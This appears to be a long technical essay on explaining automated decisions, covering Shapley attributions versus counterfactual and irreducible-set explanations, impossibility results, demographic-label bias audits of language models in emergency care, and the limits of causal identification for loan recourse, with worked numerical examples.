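The case for interpretable models is weakest for data that doesn't come in tables, such as images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, and points to networks that use their explanations to compute their predictions. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from, though they are harder to train. The viewer can see which parts matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, so some of the interpretability gap remains.

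Medical imaging has made little use of interpretable models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from October 2026, found that only 18.8 percent of studies included any form of explanation, mostly heat maps, and that interpretable models remained largely unexplored. Nobody yet knows how much using them there would reduce accuracy.

Large language models are even harder to explain because they have billions of interacting parameters and no short list of inputs to tabulate. According to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, an August 2026 review, the usual post-hoc methods offer limited insight into these models' decisions, and attempts to trace their internal computation are promising but not ready for clinical use.

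Rudin's proposed rule would allow a black box in these cases, because it applies only where an equally accurate readable model exists. Oversight would then have to rely mostly on testing, and for language models that act as agents, the tests would have to cover more than the models' answers. Afroogh and colleagues argue that when several agents call on one another and on outside tools, errors can arise from the interaction even if each model passes its own tests. They recommend tamper-resistant logs of what each agent did and automatic enforcement of limits while the system runs.

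## Do explanations name the inputs that changed the decision?

Tests can also help settle the argument about explanations, because anyone who can run a model can change the inputs an explanation names and see whether the decision changes.

### Three inputs and one cutoff

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A model uses three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and approves an application if:

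0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

One applicant has a 1 for every input and scores 0.6, so the model approves. To find each input's share of the decision, we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, start with every input at a baseline of 0, and switch the inputs to 1 one at a time. The score reaches the 0.5 needed for approval only once x₁ and at least one other input have switched. In four of the six possible orders, x₁ comes second or third and turns a refusal into an approval. Switching x₂ does this only in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, and switching x₃ only in the order x₁, x₃, x₂. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for x₁ and 1/6 each for x₂ and x₃.

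Changing the inputs back to 0 gives a different result. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 0.2, and the model refuses. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, and the model still approves. Setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0 lowers it to 0.4, and the model refuses. The two irreducible sets, meaning sets that flip the decision only when every input in them is changed, are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

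The share of 1/6 for x₂ is a correct average over the six orders. But the applicant can't tell from the three shares that losing x₂ alone wouldn't change the decision, or that losing x₂ and x₃ together would lead to a denial.

### Two objections to explaining decisions by shares

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* makes two objections to using feature attribution for decisions. The first is that an input can have a large share of the score without affecting the decision. Moving the cutoff in the three-input example shows how this happens:

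| Cutoff | Shares of the score | Shares of the decision | Irreducible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | {x₁} |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |

The shares of the score are the same in every row because the cutoff isn't part of the score. But x₂ has no effect on the decision when the cutoff is 0.4, and is as decisive as x₁ when the cutoff is 0.6. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* gives a more extreme example, with a score of 22 and a cutoff of 1. The input with the largest share, 10 of the 22 points, never affects the decision, because it only raises scores that have already passed the cutoff.

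A lender can avoid this problem by dividing up the decision instead of the score. The second objection is that even these shares don't show what would change the decision. Suppose one lender refuses anyone with either a recent missed payment or heavy debts, while another refuses only people with both. Both lenders refuse an applicant with both problems, and each problem gets a share of one half. The applicant would have to fix both problems to satisfy the first lender, but only one to satisfy the second.

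An input with a share of zero can also matter. In another of the examples, one input pushes the decision towards approval in two of the six orders, towards refusal in two others, and makes no difference in the remaining two. These effects average to zero, although changing that input alone would flip the decision.

### Loans, advertisements and charity letters

The same paper compares SHAP with irreducible sets in three case studies. The first uses 71,938 loans from LendingClub and a simulated lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 23 percent. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals examined.

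One of these applicants had asked for $28,000 and had six irreducible sets. Reducing the loan to the average of $11,878 was enough by itself to change the decision, and so was raising both income and length of credit history to their averages. According to SHAP, the same inputs were most important for another applicant, but that applicant had 15 irreducible sets, only one of which matched any of the first applicant's.

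The pattern in the two-lender example also appeared in these data. When the researchers let only the loan amount and income vary for the second applicant, changing either one alone reversed the refusal, and each had a share of 0.5. When they lowered the lender's permitted risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but each share was still 0.5.

In the second study, an imaginary company advertises to Facebook users whom a model predicts to be over 50, based on which of 10,822 pages they have liked. One of the users it targets is 34. The researchers ran SHAP five times to find the three pages that contributed most to this decision, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five lists. The lists differed because SHAP estimates each page's contribution from a sample of the possible combinations of the 64 pages this user had liked. Taking eight times as many samples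 made the lists agree, but increased the time for each run from 3 to 21 seconds. The search for irreducible sets took a tenth of a second. The instability comes from the estimates and not from Shapley values themselves, but a company that used these estimates to show customers the top three reasons for a decision would be showing them a list that depended partly on chance.

In the third study, a charity writes to the households with the highest expected donations. One model predicts the chance of a donation, another predicts its size, and the system multiplies the two. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, yet it belonged to all six irreducible sets for the decision to write. Some inputs with high SHAP values belonged to none of them. This comparison mainly supports the first objection, because the SHAP values divide up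 two separate predictions, while the irreducible sets explain the combined decision.

These studies show that the problems occur with real data, but not how often. The decision-makers are simulated, and the detailed comparisons cover only a few cases. Irreducible sets also depend on the replacement values, as SHAP does. When the researchers replaced the loan applicants' inputs with values typical of similar applicants the lender would accept, the loan amount disappeared from every explanation and low income became the main reason.

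### How often the top-ranked inputs matter

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues measured how often highly ranked inputs pass such tests. An input is necessary if the decision changes when the input changes, and sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever the other inputs are. In the three-input example, x₁ is necessary, but it contributes only 0.4, so it is not sufficient on its own. Together, x₁ and x₂ are sufficient.

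Few inputs to a realistic model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so the researchers measured how necessary and how sufficient each input was. For necessity, they counted how often a counterfactual search could flip the decision by changing only that input. For sufficiency, they held the input fixed, let the search change all the others, and recorded how far its success rate fell. They ran the search with both Wachter's method and DiCE on 200 cases from each of three datasets.

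On German credit records with 20 inputs, the three inputs that LIME or SHAP ranked highest never had a necessity above 50 percent, and often had one below 30 percent. The pattern was similar but weaker on census income data. Sufficiency was close to zero in both datasets because the search could almost always flip the decision without changing the top-ranked input.

The result was different on LendingClub's data, which include a loan grade that the company assigns from the credit score and other factors. LIME ranked this grade first in 98 percent of cases and SHAP in 73 percent. Changing the input that LIME ranked first was almost always enough to flip the decision, at least when the search had to find only one counterfactual. Attribution therefore does much better at this test when a single input dominates the model.

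Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues conclude that top-ranked inputs are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Fixing one input out of 20 can rarely preserve a decision while the other 19 change, so the finding about sufficiency is less damaging than it sounds. The researchers also point out that changing the inputs outside the top three could flip nearly every decision on the German records, but this compares changing 17 inputs together with changing one alone. The rankings were mostly in the right order, with changes to higher-ranked inputs flipping more decisions. The main exception was LIME's second-ranked input in the income data, which was usually education.

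The rankings were less reliable in a hospital example with 222 inputs, where a neural network predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted. Changing the input that LIME ranked third flipped almost twice as many decisions as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked input was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. LIME gave more weight to patients' complaints, while SHAP gave more to their demographic details. A hospital that used only LIME to check its model could therefore wrongly conclude that race and sex hardly mattered.

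*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applied measures of necessity and sufficiency to geological data used to assess drilling prospects. It found that inputs LIME or SHAP ranked above others sometimes did not rank above them in necessity or sufficiency.

### An impossibility theorem

All of these results come from particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing an input. The theorem has three main assumptions:

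- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score. It is also linear, which here means that if the inputs' effects simply add up, each input gets the share it would get in a model of its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the score along a path from the baseline to the actual inputs.
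- The input can take any value in a range around the person's own, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich family, including at least all functions made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone wants to use the attribution to tell whether increasing an input would raise or lower the score. Call the chance of a correct answer "specificity" when the score would rise and "sensitivity" when it would fall, taking the least favourable model in each case. Then, for any way of reading the attribution:

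specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no method of reading the shares can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the person's inputs but have the same attribution. For example, a score might depend only on job tenure. The baseline is someone with no tenure and a score of 0, and the applicant has five years and a score of 0.5. In one model, the score rises by 0.1 a year. In the other, it rises to 0.8 at two years and then falls by 0.1 a year. Because attributions must add up to the difference in scores, job tenure gets +0.5 in both models. But a sixth year would raise the first score to 0.6 and lower the second to 0.4. If other inputs were added to the score, linearity would keep the attribution for job tenure at +0.5.

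A positive share therefore doesn't imply that more of the input would help, nor does a share of zero imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second inference when it concluded, from Shapley values close to zero, that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods correctly recover the effect of a change. It also doesn't cover the gradient, which is the slope of the score at the person's inputs and is reliable for small enough changes, or LIME, which lacks the completeness property. If a lender has required its model's score to rise with income, it knows the direction of income's effect from that requirement, not from the shares.

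The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP could still do well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. They first calculated SHAP's average performance on a very simple family of one-input models. The sign of the share gave the wrong direction 25 to 50 percent of the time, which is better than tossing a coin but poor for such easy models.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering an input would raise the output, and which inputs the output was especially sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images. These experiments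 are stronger evidence against using SHAP for advice than the theorem is, because they involve ordinary networks trained on real data.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to run the model repeatedly. To find out whether the score responds to an input, one can try *n* random values near the person's own and see whether any of them changes the score by more than ε. If the score does respond, the chance of detecting this is at least:

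1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the range, and L is the most the score can change per unit of input. With L equal to 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender can easily run its own model that many times, but an applicant who can only submit one application at a time can't.

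### What defenders of attribution reply

One reply is that these tests judge Shapley values on something they were not designed to measure. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports earlier work showing that each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient an input is when added to a particular group of others. Counterfactual searches look for necessary inputs. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues draw a similar distinction and recommend using both kinds of explanation. On this view, x₂ correctly receives a share of 1/6 because it can help secure an approval, even though this applicant does not need it.

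This is a good defence of attribution as a summary of a model. It is weaker when a lender gives an applicant the shares as reasons for a refusal, because the applicant is likely to assume that changing a listed input would help.

A second reply is to change the baseline. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, attribute much of the problem to comparing each person with the whole population. Their method, CF-SHAP, compares a refused applicant with the 100 most similar people the model accepts. It also adds an arrow to each input, showing whether those people's average value is higher or lower than the applicant's.

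Albini and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan tested CF-SHAP by assuming that people would change only the few inputs that counted most against them, in the directions shown, until the decision flipped. They measured effort by how many places a person would have to move up or down the population's ranking on each input. On two credit datasets and one about wine, the changes based on CF-SHAP required less effort than those based on SHAP more often than they required more, whichever of three ordinary baselines SHAP used.

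The comparison favours CF-SHAP because its arrows came from each applicant's own neighbours, while the ordinary versions had to use one set of arrows for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the arrows and not the new baseline. The test also depends on assumptions about how people would respond, which the researchers acknowledge, and ignores causal links between inputs.

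Counterfactual baselines also don't remove the second objection. In the three-input example, setting each irreducible set to 0 in turn gives two refusals, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which can serve as baselines. With the first baseline, x₁ gets the whole share. With the second, x₂ and x₃ get half each, because either one is enough to restore the approval. The averages are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These shares are closer to what would flip the decision, since x₂ and x₃ together now count as much as x₁. But x₂ still has a positive share, and the applicant can't tell from the shares that changing x₂ alone would make no difference. The applicant would see this immediately if given the two counterfactuals themselves.

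### Changing a patient's details in a language model

A large language model has no fixed list of inputs, but an auditor can change one detail in a text and compare the answers. Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this for emergency medicine in 2025. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, kept the symptoms the same, and varied details such as race, sexuality, income and housing. The audit produced more than 1.7 million responses.

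The labels often changed the recommendations. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled as high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models showed these patterns, and that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

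Only the label changed in each case, so the comparison isolates the label's effect on the model. This is an input counterfactual, so it doesn't show how a homeless patient's health would have differed if they had had a home. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor may have good reason to treat someone without housing differently. But UCSF notes that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

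Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the audit on OpenAI's GPT-5, using 500 cases, 32 labels and a version of each case with no label. They found no improvement over the earlier GPT-4o, and some results seemed worse. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 percent of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures aren't estimates for the models hospitals could choose today.

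Other audits have found similar effects in different models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance affected their answers more often than education did, and the effects varied by model and task. Qwen, for example, suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

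Instructions can reduce these effects but don't reliably remove them. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67 percent of cases for GPT-4o. Omar and colleagues also inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise ordinary cases, and GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65 percent of runs. Adding one prompt cut this to about 8 percent. The audits so far have used written cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says the 2025 study's team next plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals.

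### Checking a language model's own reasons

A language model can also write out reasons for its answer. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that in emergency triage, language models handled missing data and distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on) better than traditional machine learning did. The paper treats written reasons as another advantage in this setting. But those reasons are also model output, and they can be plausible without naming what affected the answer.

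Audits like Omar's offer a way to check whether a justification names the input that changed the decision. Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment for a patient described as gay, but not for the same patient without that label. If this happens consistently over repeated runs, the label changed the recommendation. A justification that mentions only the patient's symptoms would then omit the label, even if every symptom it lists is real. Omar and colleagues asked the models about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, so their results show that labels affect the answers, but not whether the models' justifications would mention the labels.

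A user can also ask a language model for a counterfactual, such as what change to a loan application would have led it to recommend approval. The answer is less reliable evidence than a counterfactual from a search, because a search runs the model on the changed inputs before reporting them, while a language model may only predict how it would respond. The user can test the answer by submitting the changed application in a separate conversation, several times if the results vary. If the model still recommends refusal, the counterfactual was wrong. If it recommends approval, the user can also try smaller changes, because rewriting most of an application could reverse the recommendation without showing which detail mattered.

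## What data cannot reveal about the causal model

A lender can rerun its model with a higher salary, but it can't observe what would have happened if the applicant had earned more, so a causal explanation depends on what data and assumptions can establish. Identification is the question of whether the available data and stated assumptions determine the answer to a causal question. If they don't, more data of the same kind won't help, because causal models that give different answers fit all of it equally well.

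The uncertainty can lie in the causal graph, in the equations, or in the applicant's own unobserved factors.

### Different graphs behind the same data

In the loan example, let each extra unit of income raise expenditure by 0.5. Income then has a variance of 1, expenditure has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. Two other models produce exactly the same figures:

- **Expenditure affects income.** Income = 0.4 × expenditure + an unobserved factor with variance 0.8. For example, parents who cut their childcare may have to work fewer hours.
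- **A common cause affects both.** C is how expensive the applicant's city is, with variance 1. Income = 0.5 × C + a factor with variance 0.75, and expenditure = C + a factor with variance 0.25.

The refused applicant earns 1, spends 0.5 and needs a difference of 1. The three models disagree about what would work:

| Causal graph | Raise income to 1.5 | Cut expenditure to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects expenditure | 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 (refused) | 1 − 0 = 1 (approved) |
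| Expenditure affects income | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 (approved) | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 (refused) |
| Common cause only | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 (approved) | 1 − 0 = 1 (approved) |

Collecting more applications, however many, would not show which row is right. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that data on two correlated variables fit either causal direction equally well, so the direction has to come from experts or from further assumptions, such as one about the shape of the noise.

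The direction also matters to someone investigating why a model has become less accurate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, consider a model that predicts an outcome by multiplying one input by a fixed number φ. Either the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input. In both cases the effect equals the cause plus noise with variance 1, and the cause has a variance of 1 and an average that moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The average squared error then rises by the same amount:

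rise = (1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

With φ = 0.5 and an average that moves from 0 to 2, the rise is 0.25 × 4 = 1.

| What happened | Error before | Error after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input causes outcome, and the input shifted | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Outcome causes input, and the outcome shifted | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A hospital that knew only the size of the rise could not tell whether its patients' measurements or their illnesses had changed first. Full records provide a clue. If the outcome causes the input, the typical input at each outcome stays the same after the shift, while the typical outcome at each input changes. If the input causes the outcome, the pattern is reversed. But using this clue requires assuming that only one part of the process changed. Zhang and colleagues' method for dividing up a loss of accuracy requires the causal graph to be known already.

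### When data can show a direction

A third variable sometimes helps. Suppose job tenure affects income, which affects expenditure. Tenure and expenditure are then correlated across all applicants but not among people with the same income. The same pattern appears if both arrows are reversed, or if income affects both tenure and expenditure. These three graphs are called Markov equivalent, and this kind of pattern cannot distinguish them. But if tenure and expenditure both affect income, they are uncorrelated across all applicants and correlated among people with the same income, so the data can distinguish this graph from the other three.

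How much the data leave undecided depends on the graph. A chain of 50 variables has 50 equivalent versions, which differ only in the direction of their arrows. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) ran a method called FLOP on data from such chains. It connected the right pairs of variables but pointed the arrows at random.

Even when two variables are uncorrelated, one may still affect the other. Higher pay might raise someone's spending directly and lower it by the same amount by encouraging them to save, so the data would show no link between pay and spending. Methods that search for graphs usually assume that effects never cancel like this. This assumption is known as faithfulness, and Kugler and colleagues describe it as untestable. Other methods assume that the equations are linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve.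 Ibeling and Icard (2021) write in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data are then enough to learn every such model, provided there are no hidden confounders. These methods do not apply to the loan example because its noise follows a bell curve.

### Hidden confounders and missing repayments

The expensive city is a hidden confounder if the lender doesn't record where applicants live. If it did, an analyst could compare people in equally expensive cities and see the link between income and expenditure disappear, but this wouldn't rule out other confounders.

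Selection causes a different problem. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Suppose its staff approved low earners only when they knew that relatives would help with the payments, and didn't record this. If 90 percent of these borrowers repay, and 90 percent of high earners do too, income will appear to have no effect on repayment. Perhaps only half of the low earners without such relatives would have repaid, but the lender refused them, so it has no repayment records for them. This matters for advice on becoming a safer borrower, which depends on knowing what affects repayment.

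Selection can also distort the links between the inputs. Suppose an analyst has spending records only for approved customers. The lender accepts high spenders only if they earn a lot, so each extra unit of income appears to come with about 0.87 units of extra spending instead of the true 0.5. An applicant who needs to earn 1 unit more would be told to earn nearly 4 more. The lender could collect the missing repayment data by approving some applicants at random, but it would have to accept more defaults.

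### How well causal discovery works on real data

Causal discovery is the search for a causal graph in data. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods and a crude control that puts the variables in random order and fits regressions. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds. A perfect score is 1.

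On 13 real datasets, including ones about concrete, air pollution and cell proteins, the best method averaged 0.39. The control scored 0.20, and eight of the 17 methods scored lower. On average, only a third of the best method's arrows appeared in the published graphs. Scores also varied widely between datasets. TabCausal, the second-best method, scored 0.86 on a four-variable dataset about heart arrhythmia and zero on a four-variable dataset about ozone. On the seven datasets that included interventions, the best average was 0.46.

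These scores may be too harsh, because experts drew the reference graphs for many of the tables and nobody has verified that they are the only correct ones. But an applicant relying on a discovered graph would face the same uncertainty and have no reference graph to compare it with. Larger samples are unlikely to improve the results much. In Li and colleagues' tests on artificial data, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and the curves flattened after 2,000.

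Success on artificial data is a poor guide to success on real data. The model in *FoundCause* (2026), which was trained to detect hidden confounders as well as arrows, scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on the three artificial collections in *CausalArena*, but 0.21 on the real tables. One reason for such gaps is that artificial data can contain accidental clues. In many standard tests, variables further down the graph have larger variances, and a method that Kugler and colleagues examined uses this pattern to order the variables. In the loan example, the method would correctly put income before expenditure, but it would reverse the order if income were recorded in pence and expenditure in pounds.

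*CDFM* (2026), which introduced the method that came first on the real tables, is more optimistic. It reports strong results on a light tunnel built for causal experiments and on 95 pairs of variables where the only task was to identify which one was the cause. A lender's records are harder because they may involve many variables and hidden causes at once.

### Graphs proposed by language models

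A language model can suggest causal arrows from the names of the variables, using what people have written about them. The data lack this knowledge, so the approach makes sense in principle. It is hard to test because the standard graphs were published decades ago, and the model may have seen them in training. A method based on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on one of them, a small graph called Asia that links smoking and travel to lung disease. On a newer graph of Alzheimer's disease, published after the model's training data ended, the same method scored 0.54. Srivastava and colleagues raised this to 0.67 by combining the language model's graph with a search of the data. The five experts who drew up the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially with each other.

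Memorisation doesn't explain every good result. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to list the arrows of five published graphs. The model reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of the other four. *DMCD* (2026), which also combines a language model with data, found no evidence that its results came from memorised graphs.

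Another common error is to mistake a connection for a direct cause. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. The models answered yes for 40 percent of the pairs with only an indirect effect and 36 percent of the pairs whose true arrow pointed the other way. They gave a confidence of at least 80 percent for more than four-fifths of these mistakes. On a graph with 186 variables, their average F1 score was 0.03.

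The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better. In the loan example, mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one might do little harm, but reversing the arrow between income and expenditure would change the advice. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating a language model's arrows as suggestions to check against other evidence.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

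Plečko and colleagues show that data may not determine a causal model's equations even when the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders. They leave their variables abstract, but X could be whether an applicant has taken a budgeting course (1 for yes, 0 for no) and W a credit score. The lender approves anyone whose score is at least 1. U is an unobserved factor that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of people take the course, regardless of their U.

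- **Model A:** W = X + U
- **Model B:** W = U without the course, and W = 1 − U with it

A bell curve centred on 0 looks the same when flipped, so U and −U have the same distribution. In both models, scores have the same spread and average 0 without the course and 1 with it. A randomised experiment would also give the same results under either model, because it measures each participant's score either with the course or without it, but not both.

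For individuals, the models can give opposite answers:

| U | Score without the course | With the course, model A | With the course, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 (refused) | 0.5 (refused) | 1.5 (approved) |
| 0 | 0 (refused) | 1 (approved) | 1 (approved) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (refused) | 1.5 (approved) | 0.5 (refused) |

An applicant who hasn't taken the course and scores 0.5 must have a U of 0.5. Taking the course would get this person approved under model A but would have no effect under model B.

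Model B may seem odd because the people who would score highest without the course score lowest with it. An analyst could reasonably rule it out by assuming that the course keeps people's scores in the same order, but that is an assumption about the noise rather than a finding. The example also depends on observing each person in only one condition. Data on the same people before and after the course could distinguish the models if each person's U stayed roughly the same.

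### No guarantee without the equations

Karimi and colleagues use a similar pair of models to prove their negative result about recourse. If an action changes a variable that affects other variables, nobody can in general guarantee that the action will succeed unless they know the true equations. This holds for any amount or type of data, even if the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders.

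Their example also shows that there is no general limit on how wrong a model's counterfactuals can be, even if the model fits the data perfectly. Two models agree on all observational and experimental data, but for the same person, one predicts that a variable would have been 0 and the other predicts K, where K can be any whole number.

An analyst who assumes a plausible form for the equations may often be right despite this result, but can't confirm that form from the data.

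Even the true equations may not be enough to predict the result of a change if the applicant's unobserved factors remain unknown. In another of Plečko and colleagues' examples, a lender approves people who have at least three of four things. Suppose these are a job, a home, a workplace pension and insurance. Getting a pension takes both a job and an employer that offers one, which half of employers do. An applicant with none of the four plans to find a job and buy insurance. They will be approved only if the new employer offers a pension, and nothing about a person without a job reveals whether it will. Even someone who knows every equation can therefore say only that the probability of approval is one half.

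### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are instances of a general result. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three layers, with observation at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) presents the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower layer are not enough to answer every question in a higher one. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

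The theorem is about what follows from data alone, and many causal questions can be answered once assumptions are added. *Causal programming* (2018) notes that observational data are enough to answer questions about interventions if the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders.

Ibeling and Icard show that these assumptions can't come from the data either. No assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general can be verified statistically, even by someone who knows the order in which the variables occur.

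A trial can show no effect from a drug even when the drug decides whether each patient recovers. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a patient takes the drug (X) and another sets an unobserved factor to 0 or 1. The patient recovers (Y = 1) only when X and the factor match. Half of the patients would then recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. In a trial, half of each group would recover, exactly as if the drug did nothing.

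### Questions that escape the problem

Input counterfactuals are not subject to this limit because they concern only the lender's rule, which the lender can run. Language models are similar, although their answers vary from run to run. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that the probabilities of the answers a model would have given to a different prompt take the same form as the probabilities of the answers it does give to that prompt. An auditor can therefore estimate them by running the model on that prompt.

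Karimi and colleagues' result has an exception for actions on a variable that affects none of the other inputs. Cutting expenditure to 0 in the loan example is such an action, but the analyst has to know that expenditure doesn't affect other inputs. If lower spending led to fewer hours at work, the same cut would fail.

Experiments can estimate average effects. A lender could offer the budgeting course to a random half of its refused applicants and compare how many in each half are approved later. Random assignment prevents confounding, so this requires no graph or equations. Karimi and colleagues propose estimating average effects from ordinary records instead, averaging over people who resemble the applicant in ways the action can't affect. Their method assumes nothing about the form of the equations, but it still requires the graph and the absence of hidden confounders.

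### Whether those questions are enough

One could argue that an input counterfactual and an average are enough. The input counterfactual shows why the model refused the applicant, and the average shows how often a plan works for similar people. Doctors routinely choose treatments based on trial averages. A lender that promised to say what would happen to one person would be claiming knowledge it can't check.

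But averages can hide what the person wants to know. For the applicant who scores 0.5, an experiment on the budgeting course would show that half of those who take it are approved, but model A implies that the course is certain to work for this applicant and model B that it is certain to fail. In the coin-toss example, a patient offered the drug would learn that it has no effect on average, although it could save or kill them.

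Averages can also mislead when analysts match people on the wrong things. In the pension example, suppose an experimenter gives people jobs and insurance, then looks at those who, like the applicant, have no home and no pension. All of them are refused, which suggests the plan has no chance of success. But people with a job and no pension must have an employer that doesn't offer one, whereas the applicant has no pension because they have no job. Plečko and colleagues conclude that advice needs some counterfactual reasoning. But in this case, matching only on home ownership, which the plan can't affect, gives the correct chance of success, one half.

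The argument for using averages is therefore fairly strong for advice about a future application, as long as the analyst matches people on the right characteristics and presents the result as a chance of success. It is weaker for questions about a single past case. If a patient has died and the family asks whether another drug would have saved the patient, a trial can show how often that drug works, but it can't show what the drug would have done for this patient, who can't be treated again.

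## Explaining with an incomplete causal model

A lender that knows the causal graph but not the equations can't promise an applicant that a plan for getting approved will work. It can say more if it assumes something about the equations or tracks people who apply twice. Otherwise, it can report the range of answers consistent with its data.

### Additive noise

Under additive noise, each variable equals some function of its causes plus an unobserved factor. The equation expenditure = 0.4 × income + U₂ has this form, so an analyst who knows the function can find a person's U₂ by subtracting 0.4 × income from expenditure.

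Assuming additive noise settles questions that data leave open. In the budgeting-course example, no randomised experiment can distinguish the two models, but only the one in which the course adds 1 to everyone's score has additive noise. A lender that assumes additive noise would therefore tell the applicant who scores 0.5 that the course is certain to work, and that certainty would come only from the assumption.

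The analyst still has to estimate the function, and a single fitted line or curve may be slightly wrong. In their work on imperfect causal knowledge, Karimi and colleagues average over many possible functions, giving more weight to those that fit the data well. They use a Gaussian process, a standard tool for this kind of averaging, and assume that the noise follows a bell curve. This produces a probability distribution over what would have happened to this applicant. If the lender's model gives scores from 0 to 1 and approves at 0.5, they look for the cheapest action that satisfies:

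average score after the action ≥ 0.5 + k × standard deviation of that score

A larger k makes the advice safer but more demanding.

Their other method averages over similar people. It assumes no such form and doesn't infer the applicant's own unobserved factors. For the budgeting course, it gives a chance of one half instead of certainty.

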